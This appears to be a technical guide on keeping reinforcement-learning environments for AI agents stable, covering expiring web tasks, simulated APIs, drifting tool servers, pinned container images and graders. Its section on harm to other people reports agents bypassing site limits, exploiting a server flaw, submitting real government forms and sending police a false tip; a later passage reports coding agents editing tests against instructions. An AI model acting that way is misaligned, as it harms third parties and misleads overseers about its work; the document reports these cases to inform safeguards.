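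Invalid rollouts should be excluded from both the group average and the update. If three of five rollouts succeed and two crash, counting the crashes as zeros in the average gives the three successes a positive advantage, even though no valid rollout did worse. With the crashes excluded, the remaining rewards are all equal, so each advantage is zero and the group correctly provides no learning signal.

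### What a short training run leaves open

Both training runs were short enough that few websites would change much during them. At WebGym's reported speed, collecting the 36,000 rollouts used to train its agent would take about ten hours, not counting updates to the model. *OpenWebRL*'s main run used about 300 hours of processor time on Nvidia B200 chips, or about a day and a half if it ran on eight chips.

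The results therefore show that an agent can learn from live websites over hours or days, but not that a developer can use the same tasks to train another model a year later. By then, some of the tasks will be impossible, and the rest may be easier or harder than before. *OpenWebRL* reused WebGym's tasks about five months after their release, but reports only how many remained after all its filters, not how many had expired.

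### How long a live task lasts

The best evidence on task expiry comes from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites with recordings of people completing them. About a year later, Pan and colleagues checked 780 of its tasks that didn't mention specific dates or times and found that 96 no longer applied because the sites had changed their content or operations. They then built a new set of 542 tasks, Mind2Web-Live, and followed it for three months. Seven tasks expired, and the recorded steps changed for another 11.

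Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks about two years after the collection's release. Of these, 47% were invalid or had outdated recordings. Tasks became invalid when a site changed its structure or removed a feature, or when the task itself went out of date.

The last column of the table converts these counts into yearly rates, on the assumption that tasks expire at a constant rate.

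| Tasks checked | Time covered | What the researchers counted | Share | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 542 from Mind2Web-Live | 3 months | Expired tasks | 1.3% | About 5% |
| 542 from Mind2Web-Live | 3 months | Expired tasks and changed steps | 3.3% | About 13% |
| 780 from Mind2Web, without dates | About 1 year | Tasks that no longer applied | 12.3% | About 12% |
| 650 from Mind2Web | About 2 years | Invalid tasks and outdated recordings | 47% | About 27% |

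The lowest rate is probably too low because it rests on seven tasks that the researchers had just checked. The highest rate includes tasks that an agent can still complete by a different route. Changed steps matter if the developer trains on the recordings or uses them as reference solutions, but not much if a judge model grades the result. The random sample also probably included tasks with fixed dates, which Pan and colleagues had left out.

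A developer who has 2,200 tasks and uses a judge model that reads the current page might therefore expect to lose 110 to 270 tasks in a year. If the tasks depend on recorded steps, the loss could be closer to 600, and half the collection would be out of date in a little over two years. None of these studies measured how quickly stored answers become outdated, and a task whose stored answer is a price could expire much sooner.

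Tasks with fixed dates, which make up about 12% of WebVoyager, expire on a known day. Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates with instructions to calculate a date when the task runs. For example, a task might ask for a hotel stay that starts 20 days from the current date. The task then stays possible, and its difficulty stays about the same.

Their audit also shows that the number of tasks judged to have expired varies widely between evaluators. Three companies that tested agents on WebVoyager removed 55, 8 and 3 tasks. The company that removed 55 called them impossible, but many were only difficult. Removing such tasks harms training, because difficult tasks that the agent can sometimes solve are the ones worth keeping.

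### Harm to other people

Training on live websites uses other people's servers. *OpenWebRL* acknowledges this and limited the rate of its requests. Site owners who install CAPTCHAs usually want to keep automated visitors out, and Akkil and colleagues consider it ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs by themselves.

Agents can also take actions on a live site that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed data restrictions, and used link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations, according to Search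 Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Two of the cases are especially relevant to training environments. In one, a model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover the incident until more than two months later.

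These incidents happened during evaluations and internal use, not training. Reinforcement learning could make such behaviour more common, because a workaround that completes the task earns the same reward as a legitimate solution. Written instructions may not prevent it. Search Engine Journal reports that in another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A developer who trains on live sites should therefore have the browser block all form submissions except those a task needs, such as a search.

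## Keeping APIs and search tools stable: recorded, simulated and live responses

An API call is easier to record than a web page because the agent sends a function name and some arguments, such as a search for "blue cotton shirt" in size M, and gets back a short text. During training, a developer can replay a stored reply, have a language model make one up, or pass the call on to the real service. All three let some drift through, but of different kinds.

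### Which API changes a grader would notice

Suppose a shop has an API that returns products and prices, and a task asks for the cheapest blue cotton shirt in stock. The changes below are invented.

| Change | What the agent receives | What the grader records |
|---|---|---|
| The API disappears | An error on every call | Failures in every rollout |
| The shop renames a field | `unit_price` instead of `price` | Nothing unusual, unless the grader's own code reads `price` and crashes |
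| A default changes | A valid list that now includes sold-out shirts | Wrong answers from agents that rely on the old default |
| The shop limits traffic | Errors in some rollouts | A mixture of passes and failures |
| Prices change | A valid list with new prices | Failures for agents that report the new price |

Only the renamed field is likely to stop the grader. The missing API and the traffic limit leave errors in the logs, but a grader that checks only the final answer counts them as ordinary failures. The other two changes are silent, meaning they produce no errors.

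Kim and Kang found a changed default in the Azure MCP server as well as the GitHub server. When a request leaves out the setting for public network access, version 2.0.0-beta.31 turns access on and beta.32 turns it off. A grader that checks only whether the new resource exists would pass the result from either version.

Agents often miss such changes too. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 16 tasks after replacing some tools with copies that had the same descriptions but returned altered results. Of the 1,476 calls they could check, 93 returned a wrong value, and at least one wrong value appeared in 15 of the 16 tasks. Measured task success was 100% with or without the altered tools.

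### What happened to ToolBench

ToolBench, released in 2023, is a large set of tasks that use real APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce ToolBench's published results some months later. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each of 16,464 APIs, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded.

| Result of the call | APIs |
|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 |
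| Error in ToolBench's own processing of the documentation | 4,247 |
| Could not connect, including timeouts and rate limits | 2,426 |
| Not authorised | 1,058 |
| Parameter error | 591 |
| Not found | 583 |
| Other | 248 |

The remaining 55.6% of APIs failed, but nearly half of these failures were processing errors in ToolBench's own software, which Guo and colleagues repaired. The other 4,906 failures make up 30% of all the APIs, or 40% if the APIs with processing errors are left out, and some were probably temporary, such as timeouts. Later papers often overstate the drift by citing the full 55.6% as APIs that have gone. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls them no longer available.

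Scores fell more for some models than for others. On one group of 200 tasks, the pass rate of ToolLLaMA, an open model for tool use, fell from the published 57% to 34% when it could go back and try other calls, and from 25% to 15% when it could not. GPT-3.5's pass rate fell only from 54.5% to 53.2% when it could go back.

An unreliable judge explains part of this movement. ToolBench used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each task was solvable, and counted any task judged unsolvable as a pass. In three repeats with the same model and tasks, the pass rate ranged from 46.5% to 55.0%. This 8.5-point range does not easily explain ToolLLaMA's 23-point loss. Guo and colleagues also deliberately switched off up to half of the working tools, and pass rates dropped considerably.

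### One call through StableToolBench

StableToolBench puts a server between the agent and the APIs. The server first looks for a stored reply to the same call. If it has none, it calls the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply based on the API's documentation and up to five recorded examples. The server stores the new reply, so the next identical call gets the same one.

Suppose an agent asks a shop's API for blue cotton shirts in size M, sorted by price. The server builds a key from the category, the tool, the API's name and the arguments, and uses it to find a recorded reply that lists a shirt at $24. It returns that reply, and every later rollout that sends exactly the same call will also get the $24 price.

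Another agent sends the same search but adds `in_stock: true`. The key is different, so the server calls the real shop, where the shirt now costs $29, and stores that reply. A third agent limits the search to ten results while the shop's API is down, so GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible list in which the shirt costs $26, and the server stores that too.

Each call now has a stable answer, but the three answers for the same shirt are inconsistent. If the reference answer is $24, only the first agent can pass, and group-relative training will make the model less likely to add `in_stock: true`, even though adding it was sensible. A developer can avoid part of this problem by turning off the real API for the whole training run and working out the reference answers from the stored replies.

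Caching by arguments also fails when a call changes what later calls should return. If an agent lists its empty basket, adds a shirt and lists the basket again, it sends the same listing call twice, and a plain cache returns the empty basket both times.

When Guo and colleagues reran four methods whose earlier calls were in the cache, it answered about 97% of their calls, and 76% to 91% of calls from newer models. An earlier cache with 8% fewer records answered only about 35% of the calls, probably because it lacked records from runs very similar to the test runs. A model trained with reinforcement learning keeps changing, so it will probably keep making calls that nobody has recorded.

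With this server in place, switching off half of the working tools hardly affected the scores. GPT-4's pass rate, for instance, was 69.7% with all tools on and 69.9% with half off. The simulator can therefore keep tasks running, but these results don't show whether its replies are true, because the judge had no independent record of the right answers.

The simulator can also drift. GPT-4 Turbo runs on OpenAI's servers, and Guo and colleagues warn that its behaviour may change even under the same version number. When they tested two versions at two randomness settings, the agents' pass rates varied by up to 4 points. Storing an open model locally avoids this risk.

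### MirrorAPI, a model that imitates 7,000 APIs

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, trained such a model from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They sent requests written by language models to RapidAPI's working services and removed replies that contradicted the documentation. They kept about 10,000 failed calls so that the model would learn to reject bad arguments, and had GPT-4o write extra examples. The training set had 95,272 pairs of requests and replies from 7,437 APIs. They also trained the model on explanations of how the APIs might have produced their replies.

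They compared the model's replies with real ones using BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences two texts share.

| Calls tested | MirrorAPI | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful calls to APIs from the training set | 74 to 86 | 10 to 15 | 12 to 16 |
| Successful calls to new APIs | 35.6 | 13.4 | 19.2 |
| Failed calls to new APIs | 89.9 | 10.7 | 8.4 |

MirrorAPI imitates error messages well even for new APIs, perhaps because these messages vary little. Its imitations of successful replies are much less accurate when it has never seen the API. It also scored poorly on StableToolBench's own recorded calls, with a BLEU of 27.1. Guo and colleagues raised the score to 84.9 by training it further on 110,700 of those calls. Imitating a particular API therefore takes recorded calls to that API, and the imitation will go out of date along with the recordings.

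BLEU is a weak test of a simulator meant for training agents. A simulated reply with only the price wrong scores very high, but an agent that reports that price will fail. In a more useful test, several agents attempted 158 tasks whose APIs all worked. Their pass rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, but were considerably lower with GPT-4o as the simulator. Guo and colleagues did not train an agent with MirrorAPI, and the model does not imitate connection failures, which an agent also has to learn to handle.

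### Invented data and forgotten changes

Simulators have more trouble with calls that change stored data. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models the complete data of a simulated application, the code of one of its tools and a call to that tool. The models had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the data. The researchers then ran the real code and compared its results with the models' answers.

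The models got the resulting data right 99% to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something, and 3% to 12% when it made five or more changes. Some of the errors were unavoidable because the test required an exact match, including times that depend on a clock. The models also ran without extended reasoning. However, they could see the tool's code, while simulators in training often have only its documentation and the conversation so far.

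The agent may see no sign of the mistake. When a call involved three or more changes and the data came out wrong, four of the models still wrote exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. In a simulated shop, the agent might read "order placed" even though the order was never added to the purchase history. A grader that checks the history would then fail a correct rollout, while one that reads only the conversation would pass it.

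*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that a simulator may also answer the same call in the same situation differently in each rollout of a group. The paper addresses this by including earlier calls and replies in the simulator's prompt, so that the simulator can reuse a matching answer even if the agent worded the call differently. This would help with the three shirt searches above.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that simulated tool replies needn't be true. If an agent is learning to use a weather service, it matters little whether Seattle had light rain that day. The agent has to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and report what the tool returned. Simulated replies work when the grader checks the agent's report against them, but not when the reference answer comes from the real service or when later steps depend on data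 the simulator didn't keep.

Some training results support the argument. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes Simia-RL, in which one language model both simulated the tools and set the reward. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, reinforcement learning worked better with simulated tools than with real ones. The survey suggests that the simulated replies were more consistent. It also warns that a simulator departs from any real system as the agent reaches situations the simulator was not trained on. One remedy is to keep the data in a database and have each tool run a query on it. The tools are then as stable as a frozen copy of a website, and the developer doesn't have to build any pages.

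### Why search engines are the hardest case

An agent can phrase a search in many different ways, so a cache of exact queries will often have no matching entry. The search engine's rankings and the pages it links to also change over time. The correct answer may change too, for example when a question asks who holds a record.

Three projects from 2025 represent the main options for training search agents. Search-R1 uses a fixed collection of Wikipedia text, DeepResearcher searches the live web, and ZeroSearch has a language model write the search results. The projects also differ in other ways, so their scores do not reliably show which option is best.

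In a more controlled comparison, *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained two copies of an agent with identical settings, one on a local Wikipedia collection and the other on live Google results. Averaged over five tests, the copy trained on live results was 1.88 percentage points more accurate, but local training was 13 times faster and had no search fees. Each copy made only one pass through the training data. A longer run might widen the accuracy gap or give the live results more time to drift.

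A fixed collection prevents drift during training, but its documents may not match the questions to begin with. If the two come from different sources, the collection may lack the answer or contain an older one. A model that searches well then gets no reward, as happens when a reference answer is stale. *SearchGym* (2026) attributes corrupted rewards in earlier offline training to such mismatches. It uses a generated set of facts, and documents that agree with them, so that every question has an answer in the collection. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat ASearcher, an agent with web access, by an average relative margin of 10.6% across nine tests. The two agents differ in other ways too, so clean rewards may not explain the whole lead.

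*REDSearcher* (2026) stays closer to the real web by using search results and pages saved while its questions were being written, along with Wikipedia text. The collection has to contain all the evidence for each answer, including the intermediate steps, and enough irrelevant material that the agent still has to search. It was built for early experiments because live search services were unstable and costly.

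A developer can also train on a fixed collection and test on the live web. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains on ClueWeb22, a web snapshot, and tests with a live search service. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), which includes Search-R1-style training runs, tests its agents on a fixed Wikipedia collection. The fixed collection makes the methods easier to compare, but the scores don't measure how well the agents would handle live results.

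### Tool servers that change behind the same name

Many newer tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering software functions to AI agents. The agent's software gets a list of tools from a server and shows the model each tool's name, description and permitted arguments. To call a tool, the model replies with its name and arguments. Kim and Kang point out that an ordinary call doesn't identify which version of the tool the model was shown, so a server can apply new rules to a call written for the old ones.

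Third-party servers stop working quickly, far faster than live web tasks expire. *MCPEvol-Bench* checked remote servers from 1,869 code repositories every week. In the first week 72.7% worked, and by the twelfth only 52.0% did, a net loss of more than a quarter of the working servers. In the version histories of 515 servers, 54.6% of the original tools had been changed or dropped by the latest release.

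Running the servers locally prevents most of these losses. Mo and colleagues started from 5,588 server configurations, removed those that needed access keys, and packed 70 servers with 527 tools into a container. The programs stay the same, but some tools fetch news or share prices, so their replies still change. Their benchmark therefore has a judge model check a list of key points for each task instead of comparing the answer with a stored one. The best judge model agreed with people about 80% of the time.

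Chen and colleagues measured how much tool replies change when the server version stays fixed. They sent identical calls to 59 tools on 16 servers eleven times over eleven weeks, and seven tools began to give different replies. Three were weather tools with new data. A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation gradually changed all its answers. The other three changed after a reinstall, because the server's version was fixed but the version of a library it depends on was not.

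The software that connects agents to servers may not report that a tool's definition has changed. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a test server that changes a file-reading tool mid-session, removing a restriction and adding an argument but keeping the name and description. The official MCP software kits for Python and TypeScript both sent calls under the new definition without comparing it with the old one. A scanner called mcp-scan also gave no warning, because it checked only the description. Developers should save the complete tool definitions with the environment and compare them before each training run. Replaying a few recorded calls would also catch some changes in a tool's behavior that leave its definition the same.

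### Changing tool definitions on purpose

*MCPEvol-Bench* also tests how such changes affect agents. For the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 edited the code of 123 servers in up to five rounds, using 11 kinds of change found in real version histories. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the edited ones, and a judge model scored each result from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77.

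Adding tools lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points, and rewriting tool descriptions lowered them by 0.81. Removing unneeded arguments made almost no difference. In one task, where the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai, it searched by city name with the original tool and found all the trains. The edited description referred to another tool that could look up station codes, so the agent looked them up, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains. Its score fell to 5, although every call was valid.

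The models could read the new definitions, so outdated knowledge is not the only possible cause. The edited servers may have been harder to use. A check with real releases is consistent with this explanation. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on current versions of some servers and 6.63 on older ones. The developers cite this as evidence that real changes also cause losses, but the model scored higher on the newer versions. Real updates may therefore make tools easier to use, while repeated edits by a language model may make them more cluttered.

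*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) uses narrower changes that don't affect what the tool does. It renames arguments, leaves the old names in the description's examples, and adds similar tools as distractions. Because the developer makes each change, a program can translate the correct call into the new form, and the grader stays valid. The method therefore suits training as well as testing.

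Unannounced changes are harder for agents that keep notes from earlier tasks. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in 18 simulated applications with 26 unannounced changes. After the first task affected by a change, no model had recorded more than 38% of the necessary corrections. When a change altered which tools could complete an operation, the benefit of having notes fell by 37 points and was still 9 points below its earlier level by the fourth affected task. When a change altered where data was stored, the benefit had almost fully recovered by the fourth affected task.

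All three experiments tested existing models, so they show which changes cause trouble but not whether training on altered definitions would help an agent cope with the next real update.

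## Pinning the software that agent tasks depend on

Three tools in the ProbeID test changed their replies because the researchers had pinned the server but not a library it depended on. Coding and command-line tasks have this problem on a larger scale, because the program an agent works on may use dozens of libraries, each with its own release schedule.

### Containers, images and packages

Suppose an agent's task is to correct the tax calculation in a small online shop written in Python. The shop's code uses Flask, a library for building websites, and Flask uses other libraries, such as Werkzeug, which handles web requests. Werkzeug is a transitive dependency of the shop: the shop needs it only because Flask does, so the shop's programmers may never have chosen a version of it.

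Libraries usually come from a package index, a public catalogue of packages with downloadable files for each version. Python's index is PyPI, and most people install from it with a program called pip. Linux systems such as Ubuntu have their own indexes for compilers and other system programs, and users install from those with a tool called apt.

To give every rollout the same starting files, developers run it in a container, like those that hold WebArena's sites. A container shares the core of the machine's operating system but gets its own files from an image, a read-only snapshot that developers build from a recipe called a Dockerfile. The shop's recipe could have three lines:

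```
FROM python:3.11
RUN pip install flask
COPY shop /shop
```

The first line starts from a ready-made image that contains Python 3.11, the second installs the newest Flask, and the third copies in the shop's code. An image built in January contains the versions available in January, and every container started from it begins with the same files. If the developer runs the recipe again in June, it may install newer versions of Flask and Werkzeug. The first line can also give a different result, because the publisher can attach the name `python:3.11` to a newer image.

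Writing `flask==3.0.0` pins Flask but not Werkzeug, a package Flask depends on. A lock file pins both by listing the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. To pin the ready-made image, the developer specifies its digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents.

```
FROM python:3.11@sha256:<digest>
COPY requirements.lock /tmp/
RUN pip install --require-hashes -r /tmp/requirements.lock
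COPY shop /shop
```

The `--require-hashes` option makes pip reject any file that differs from the one recorded in the lock file.

### How a fixed image still drifts

A task that installs software during the rollout gets whatever version the package index offers that day. Installing with apt can also fail, because the image may contain a copy of the index from the day of the build. Archives usually delete old files when they publish new versions, so apt requests a file that no longer exists and gets a 404 error. Refreshing the index first avoids the error, but apt then installs the current version instead of the one the task's writer tested.

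A task that downloads a video, a dataset or a web page from the internet depends on whoever hosts that content. The download can change or disappear even if the task's software image stays identical.

Rebuilding the image brings in every change to its unpinned dependencies at once. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) took 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Only 3,836 (72%) still worked, a loss of at least 15% a year. A missing base image accounted for just 43 of the failures. *Taming the Drift* (2026), a study of 1,040 broken Dockerfiles, traces 65.4% of their failures to build tools, most often the package installers uv, npm and pip.

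A rebuild can also report success even though the new image contains different software. Malka and colleagues compared 1,096 rebuilt images with the originals, and only 70 had the same version of every package. In half of the 1,096 images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

Storing the finished image avoids rebuilding it, as long as nobody deletes it. The study identified 3,620 images that developers had uploaded to a registry, an online store for images, but 2,079 were no longer available. Better recipes help to some extent. Of 121 recipes for Docker's official images, 106 (88%) still built. But across the main sample, following the usual advice on pinning and tidiness explained only about 5% of the variation in whether a recipe still worked.

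### What the Terminal-Bench audit found

Terminal-Bench's first version included a task called download-youtube. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) reports that YouTube kept changing its protection against bots, so a solution could work one day and fail the next. Version 2.0 used pinned, prebuilt images, but its tasks could still reach the internet. One of them, extract-moves-from-video, also relied on YouTube. The agent had to write down every move in the text game Zork from a YouTube video.

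The later audit found 28 defective tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) attributes nine of them to external dependencies that changed after the build in its release post, while Buchanan and colleagues count 12 cases of drift in their fuller paper. Mismatches between the instruction and the grader were more common, affecting 16 tasks, and eight tasks had environment problems such as too little time or memory. Some tasks had more than one defect.

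Eight of the 12 drift tasks had no other recorded defect, so they show most clearly how drift affected scores. The pass rates combine results from all the agents tested.

| Task | What the repair changed | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| build-pov-ray | Reference solution | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| extract-moves-from-video | Instruction and environment | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| financial-document-processor | Reference solution | 61.7% | 56.7% |
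| make-doom-for-mips | Reference solution | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| mcmc-sampling-stan | Grader | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| protein-assembly | Environment and reference solution | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| rstan-to-pystan | Reference solution | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The average of these scores fell from 44.8% to 40.2% after drift was repaired. The largest drop was in overfull-hbox, whose grader had been accepting wrong outputs. Many of the smaller differences may be chance, because the repair changed only the reference solution and did not affect the agent's work. A download error stops a stored script, but an agent can look for another source.

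Most agents scored higher after all 28 repairs, though the two weakest scored slightly lower. Little of the gain came from fixing drift, so a developer who looked for drift in the average score would have missed most of it. Five tasks whose instructions and graders had disagreed account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks.

Reading the task files wasn't a reliable way to find drift. When Buchanan and colleagues had low-cost models label the defects, the models' agreement on drift was only 0.21 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.6 for the other kinds of defect. The audit therefore relied on rerunning the reference solution, which can reveal drift because it fails when the software it depends on changes.

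Even with the same image, a task that only just fits on one container service may fail on another, because services differ in how they enforce memory limits and connect to the network. The repairs gave tasks that had too few resources at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed. The agent's own software may also need something that the image lacks. Before the audit, the Chinese company Z.ai changed all 89 environments to work with the coding agent Claude Code, which had crashed in some because a system package was missing. Z.ai reported that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

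### Rebuilding the past for repository tasks

Many coding tasks come from the history of public code repositories. A task developer finds a merged pull request (a change that the project's maintainers accepted), restores the code to its state before the change, and asks the agent to make that change. The project's tests serve as the grader. Even when newly built, these tasks need old software, since code from 2021 may not run with today's libraries.

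*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng et al., 2026) contains 500 tasks from 246 repositories. Of these, 450 come from pull requests, and the other 50 require the agent to write a whole repository from a specification. To prepare an environment, a coding agent starts in a plain Ubuntu container, fetches the old code, and tries to run its tests. It installs any missing package, compiler or library and tries again. The successful commands become a Dockerfile, from which the developers build a clean image.

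Before accepting a task, the developers run the relevant tests five times and discard the task if the results vary. For tasks that repair or migrate existing code, some tests must fail before the reference change and pass after it, which shows that they detect the problem. Others must pass both before and after, which shows that the change breaks nothing else. When an agent attempts the task, the developers copy its code changes into a fresh container for grading, so leftover files and altered settings can't affect the score.

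Most candidate tasks fail the build or the repeated tests. About 1,000 of roughly 7,000 library-migration tasks passed, as did about 800 of roughly 3,000 tasks that draw on other repositories. Old software is one cause of the failures, along with unstable tests and missing system libraries.

Five runs catch very unstable tests but miss many tests that fail less often. If a test fails at random half the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in five runs is 97%. If it fails 10% of the time, the chance is 41%. Runs on one day also can't show whether the task will work next year, so the developer has to repeat them later.

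In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to old projects in a modern environment. To recover each Python project's original environment, they used its lock file or limited PyPI to packages published by the date of the project's last change. They kept a project only if its tests passed there and then failed on Python 3.13 with current packages. The resulting 193 Python projects therefore show why old code breaks, but not how often. Changes in other libraries caused 113 of the failures, and removals from Python's standard library caused another 67. Pinning the packages would not have prevented those 67 failures, so the Python version needs to be pinned too.

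The Java results come closer to a breakage rate. Of 232 projects that had not changed for at least a year, 192 passed their tests in the old environment but failed in the new one. After standard updates to the build settings, 122 still needed code changes. Actively maintained projects should break less often.

### How many training environments still run

No published study seems to have rerun one large set of coding environments at intervals and counted how many had stopped working. Teams that reuse older sets report how many tasks they can use, but they lose tasks for several reasons.

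Missing images cause only a small loss of tasks in one widely used set. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) trains on SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 tasks with published environments, and leaves out 31 (1.3%) because their images are unavailable. Tasks with available images may still have faulty tests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reran the tests for 21,099 tasks from three public sets, before and after the reference change, and kept 17,861 (85%). Some of the rejected tasks had probably been faulty since their release.

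Sets that come without images lose far more tasks. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) tried to build environments for about 6,380 tasks from SWE-bench-extra and succeeded with 3,846 (60%). It chose a Python version based on the year of the code and installed the packages the project listed. Results depend heavily on the build recipe. In *SWE-Compass* (2025), only about 2% of automated builds worked at first, and 30 experts repaired the rest by hand until about 4,000 images ran.

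*Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025), which tests how well language models set up such environments, found that build errors were the most common failure, while failures after a successful build were rare (2.63%). This supports storing built images instead of rebuilding them, but the result covers newly built images, so it doesn't show whether stored images keep working over time.

### A procedure for pinning

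A developer can prevent most of these failures with five steps. Their order matters, because cutting off the internet before storing the packages would leave some tasks without software they need.

1. Store the built images. Copy each image to a registry under your own control, and have every task refer to it by digest. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a registry of more than 20,000 images with the code already installed. Keep the Dockerfile, lock file and source code as well, because a finished image is hard to modify.

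2. Mirror the packages. Run a private index that holds every version in the lock files, along with the system packages that apt installs. If agents may choose packages for themselves, the mirror should offer what the public index offered on a fixed date. Code repositories need copies too. The developers of *daVinci-Env* (2026) keep them locally, and use base images with the common software installed, because downloads during builds often timed out.

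3. Fix the clock. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, recommends a setting called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, but this controls only the timestamps that the build writes into files. A running container still takes its date from the host machine, so a test can fail when a stored certificate expires. Tools such as libfaketime can give a program a chosen date. If the mirror uses encrypted connections, its own certificate must be valid on that date.

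4. Cut network access. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training on about 280 repository tasks in containers with no network, to stop the agent fetching answers or causing harm. This also removes drift from outside. Tasks that install packages can have access to the mirror and nothing else, and those that need a web service can use recorded or simulated replies. Run every reference solution after the cut, since any hidden download will now cause a visible break.

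5. Rebuild on a schedule. Every few months, build each image again from the mirror, run the reference solution and the tests, and keep the old image until the new one passes. A rebuild from the public index is also worth trying, because it shows which packages have moved on. The developers of *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) plan periodic rebuilds, and Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes version numbers for recording such changes.

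An agent can help repair a failed rebuild, but the developer should check that it hasn't altered the tests. Five agent systems in Lin and colleagues' study got between 36.8% and 51.8% of the Python projects to pass their tests on modern software. Four of them often edited the tests despite instructions not to, and their success rates fell to between 19.7% and 24.4% when the researchers undid those edits.

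### What pinning costs

The storage needed for images depends on how many tasks share each one. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), SWE-Gym needs about 6 TB for 2,400 tasks because each has its own image, or about 2.5 GB per task. SWE-smith lets tasks share images and fits 50,000 into about 295 GB, or about 6 MB per task. However, a fault in a shared image affects every task that uses it.

Storing 6 TB is cheap compared with writing the tasks. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, it costs $150 a month, less than the price of most individual commercial tasks. Moving the images to the training machines may cost more than storing them, especially if each rollout runs on a different machine.

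Cutting network access also stops agents from searching the web, which they do in practice. On *BeyondSWE*, GPT-5.4 in the Codex agent scored 48.48 with its usual prompt and 56.65 with one that encouraged it to search the web. An agent that trains only offline gets no practice at finding documentation or checking whether it applies to the installed version.

Frozen images also keep agents working with old libraries. A model may then learn to write calls that current versions have removed, and get little practice at upgrading. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 203 real upgrades that required changes to the code. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, completed 100. Agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others. The study did not compare agents trained on old libraries with agents trained on new ones, so it can't show whether frozen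 training environments contribute to these failures.

A developer can add newer libraries without giving up fixed images. In *BeyondSWE*'s 178 migration tasks, the image contains the upgraded library, and the agent has to adapt project code written for the old one. Luo and colleagues give a way to confirm that such a task depends on the upgrade. The new tests must fail with only the upgrade, fail with only the code repair, and pass with both.

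## Writing graders that stay correct

Pinned software and frozen data keep an environment from changing, but developers sometimes upgrade it on purpose, and live sites change anyway. Whether a grader stays correct after a change depends on what it checks. If the task is to buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt, a grader could check the agent's final message, the order page, the shop's database, the browser's network traffic or screenshots of the attempt. The examples in the table are invented.

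| Grader | What it depends on | A change that breaks it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text match | The stored answer and its wording | The price rises from $18.50 to $21 | Correct rollouts fail |
| Page-element check | The page's code | A redesign renames the box that shows the latest order | Correct rollouts fail |
| Comparison of database states | The database's tables and fields | An upgrade moves orders to a new table | Correct rollouts fail, or the grader crashes |
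| Recorded network traffic | The addresses and fields of the site's requests | The shop sends orders to a new address | Correct rollouts fail |
| Judge model | The model's version, its instructions and the evidence it receives | The provider updates the model | Errors in either direction |

A redesign affects page-element checks first, because the requests and the database often stay the same when the page changes. Most of the resulting errors are false fails, but a check that something is absent can produce false passes. Suppose the task is to empty the basket, and the grader passes any rollout that leaves no element called "cart-item" on the basket page. Once a redesign renames that element, every rollout passes. If the grader also checked for an element that must be present, the redesign would cause failures that someone can notice.

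### WebArena Verified's audit of 812 tasks

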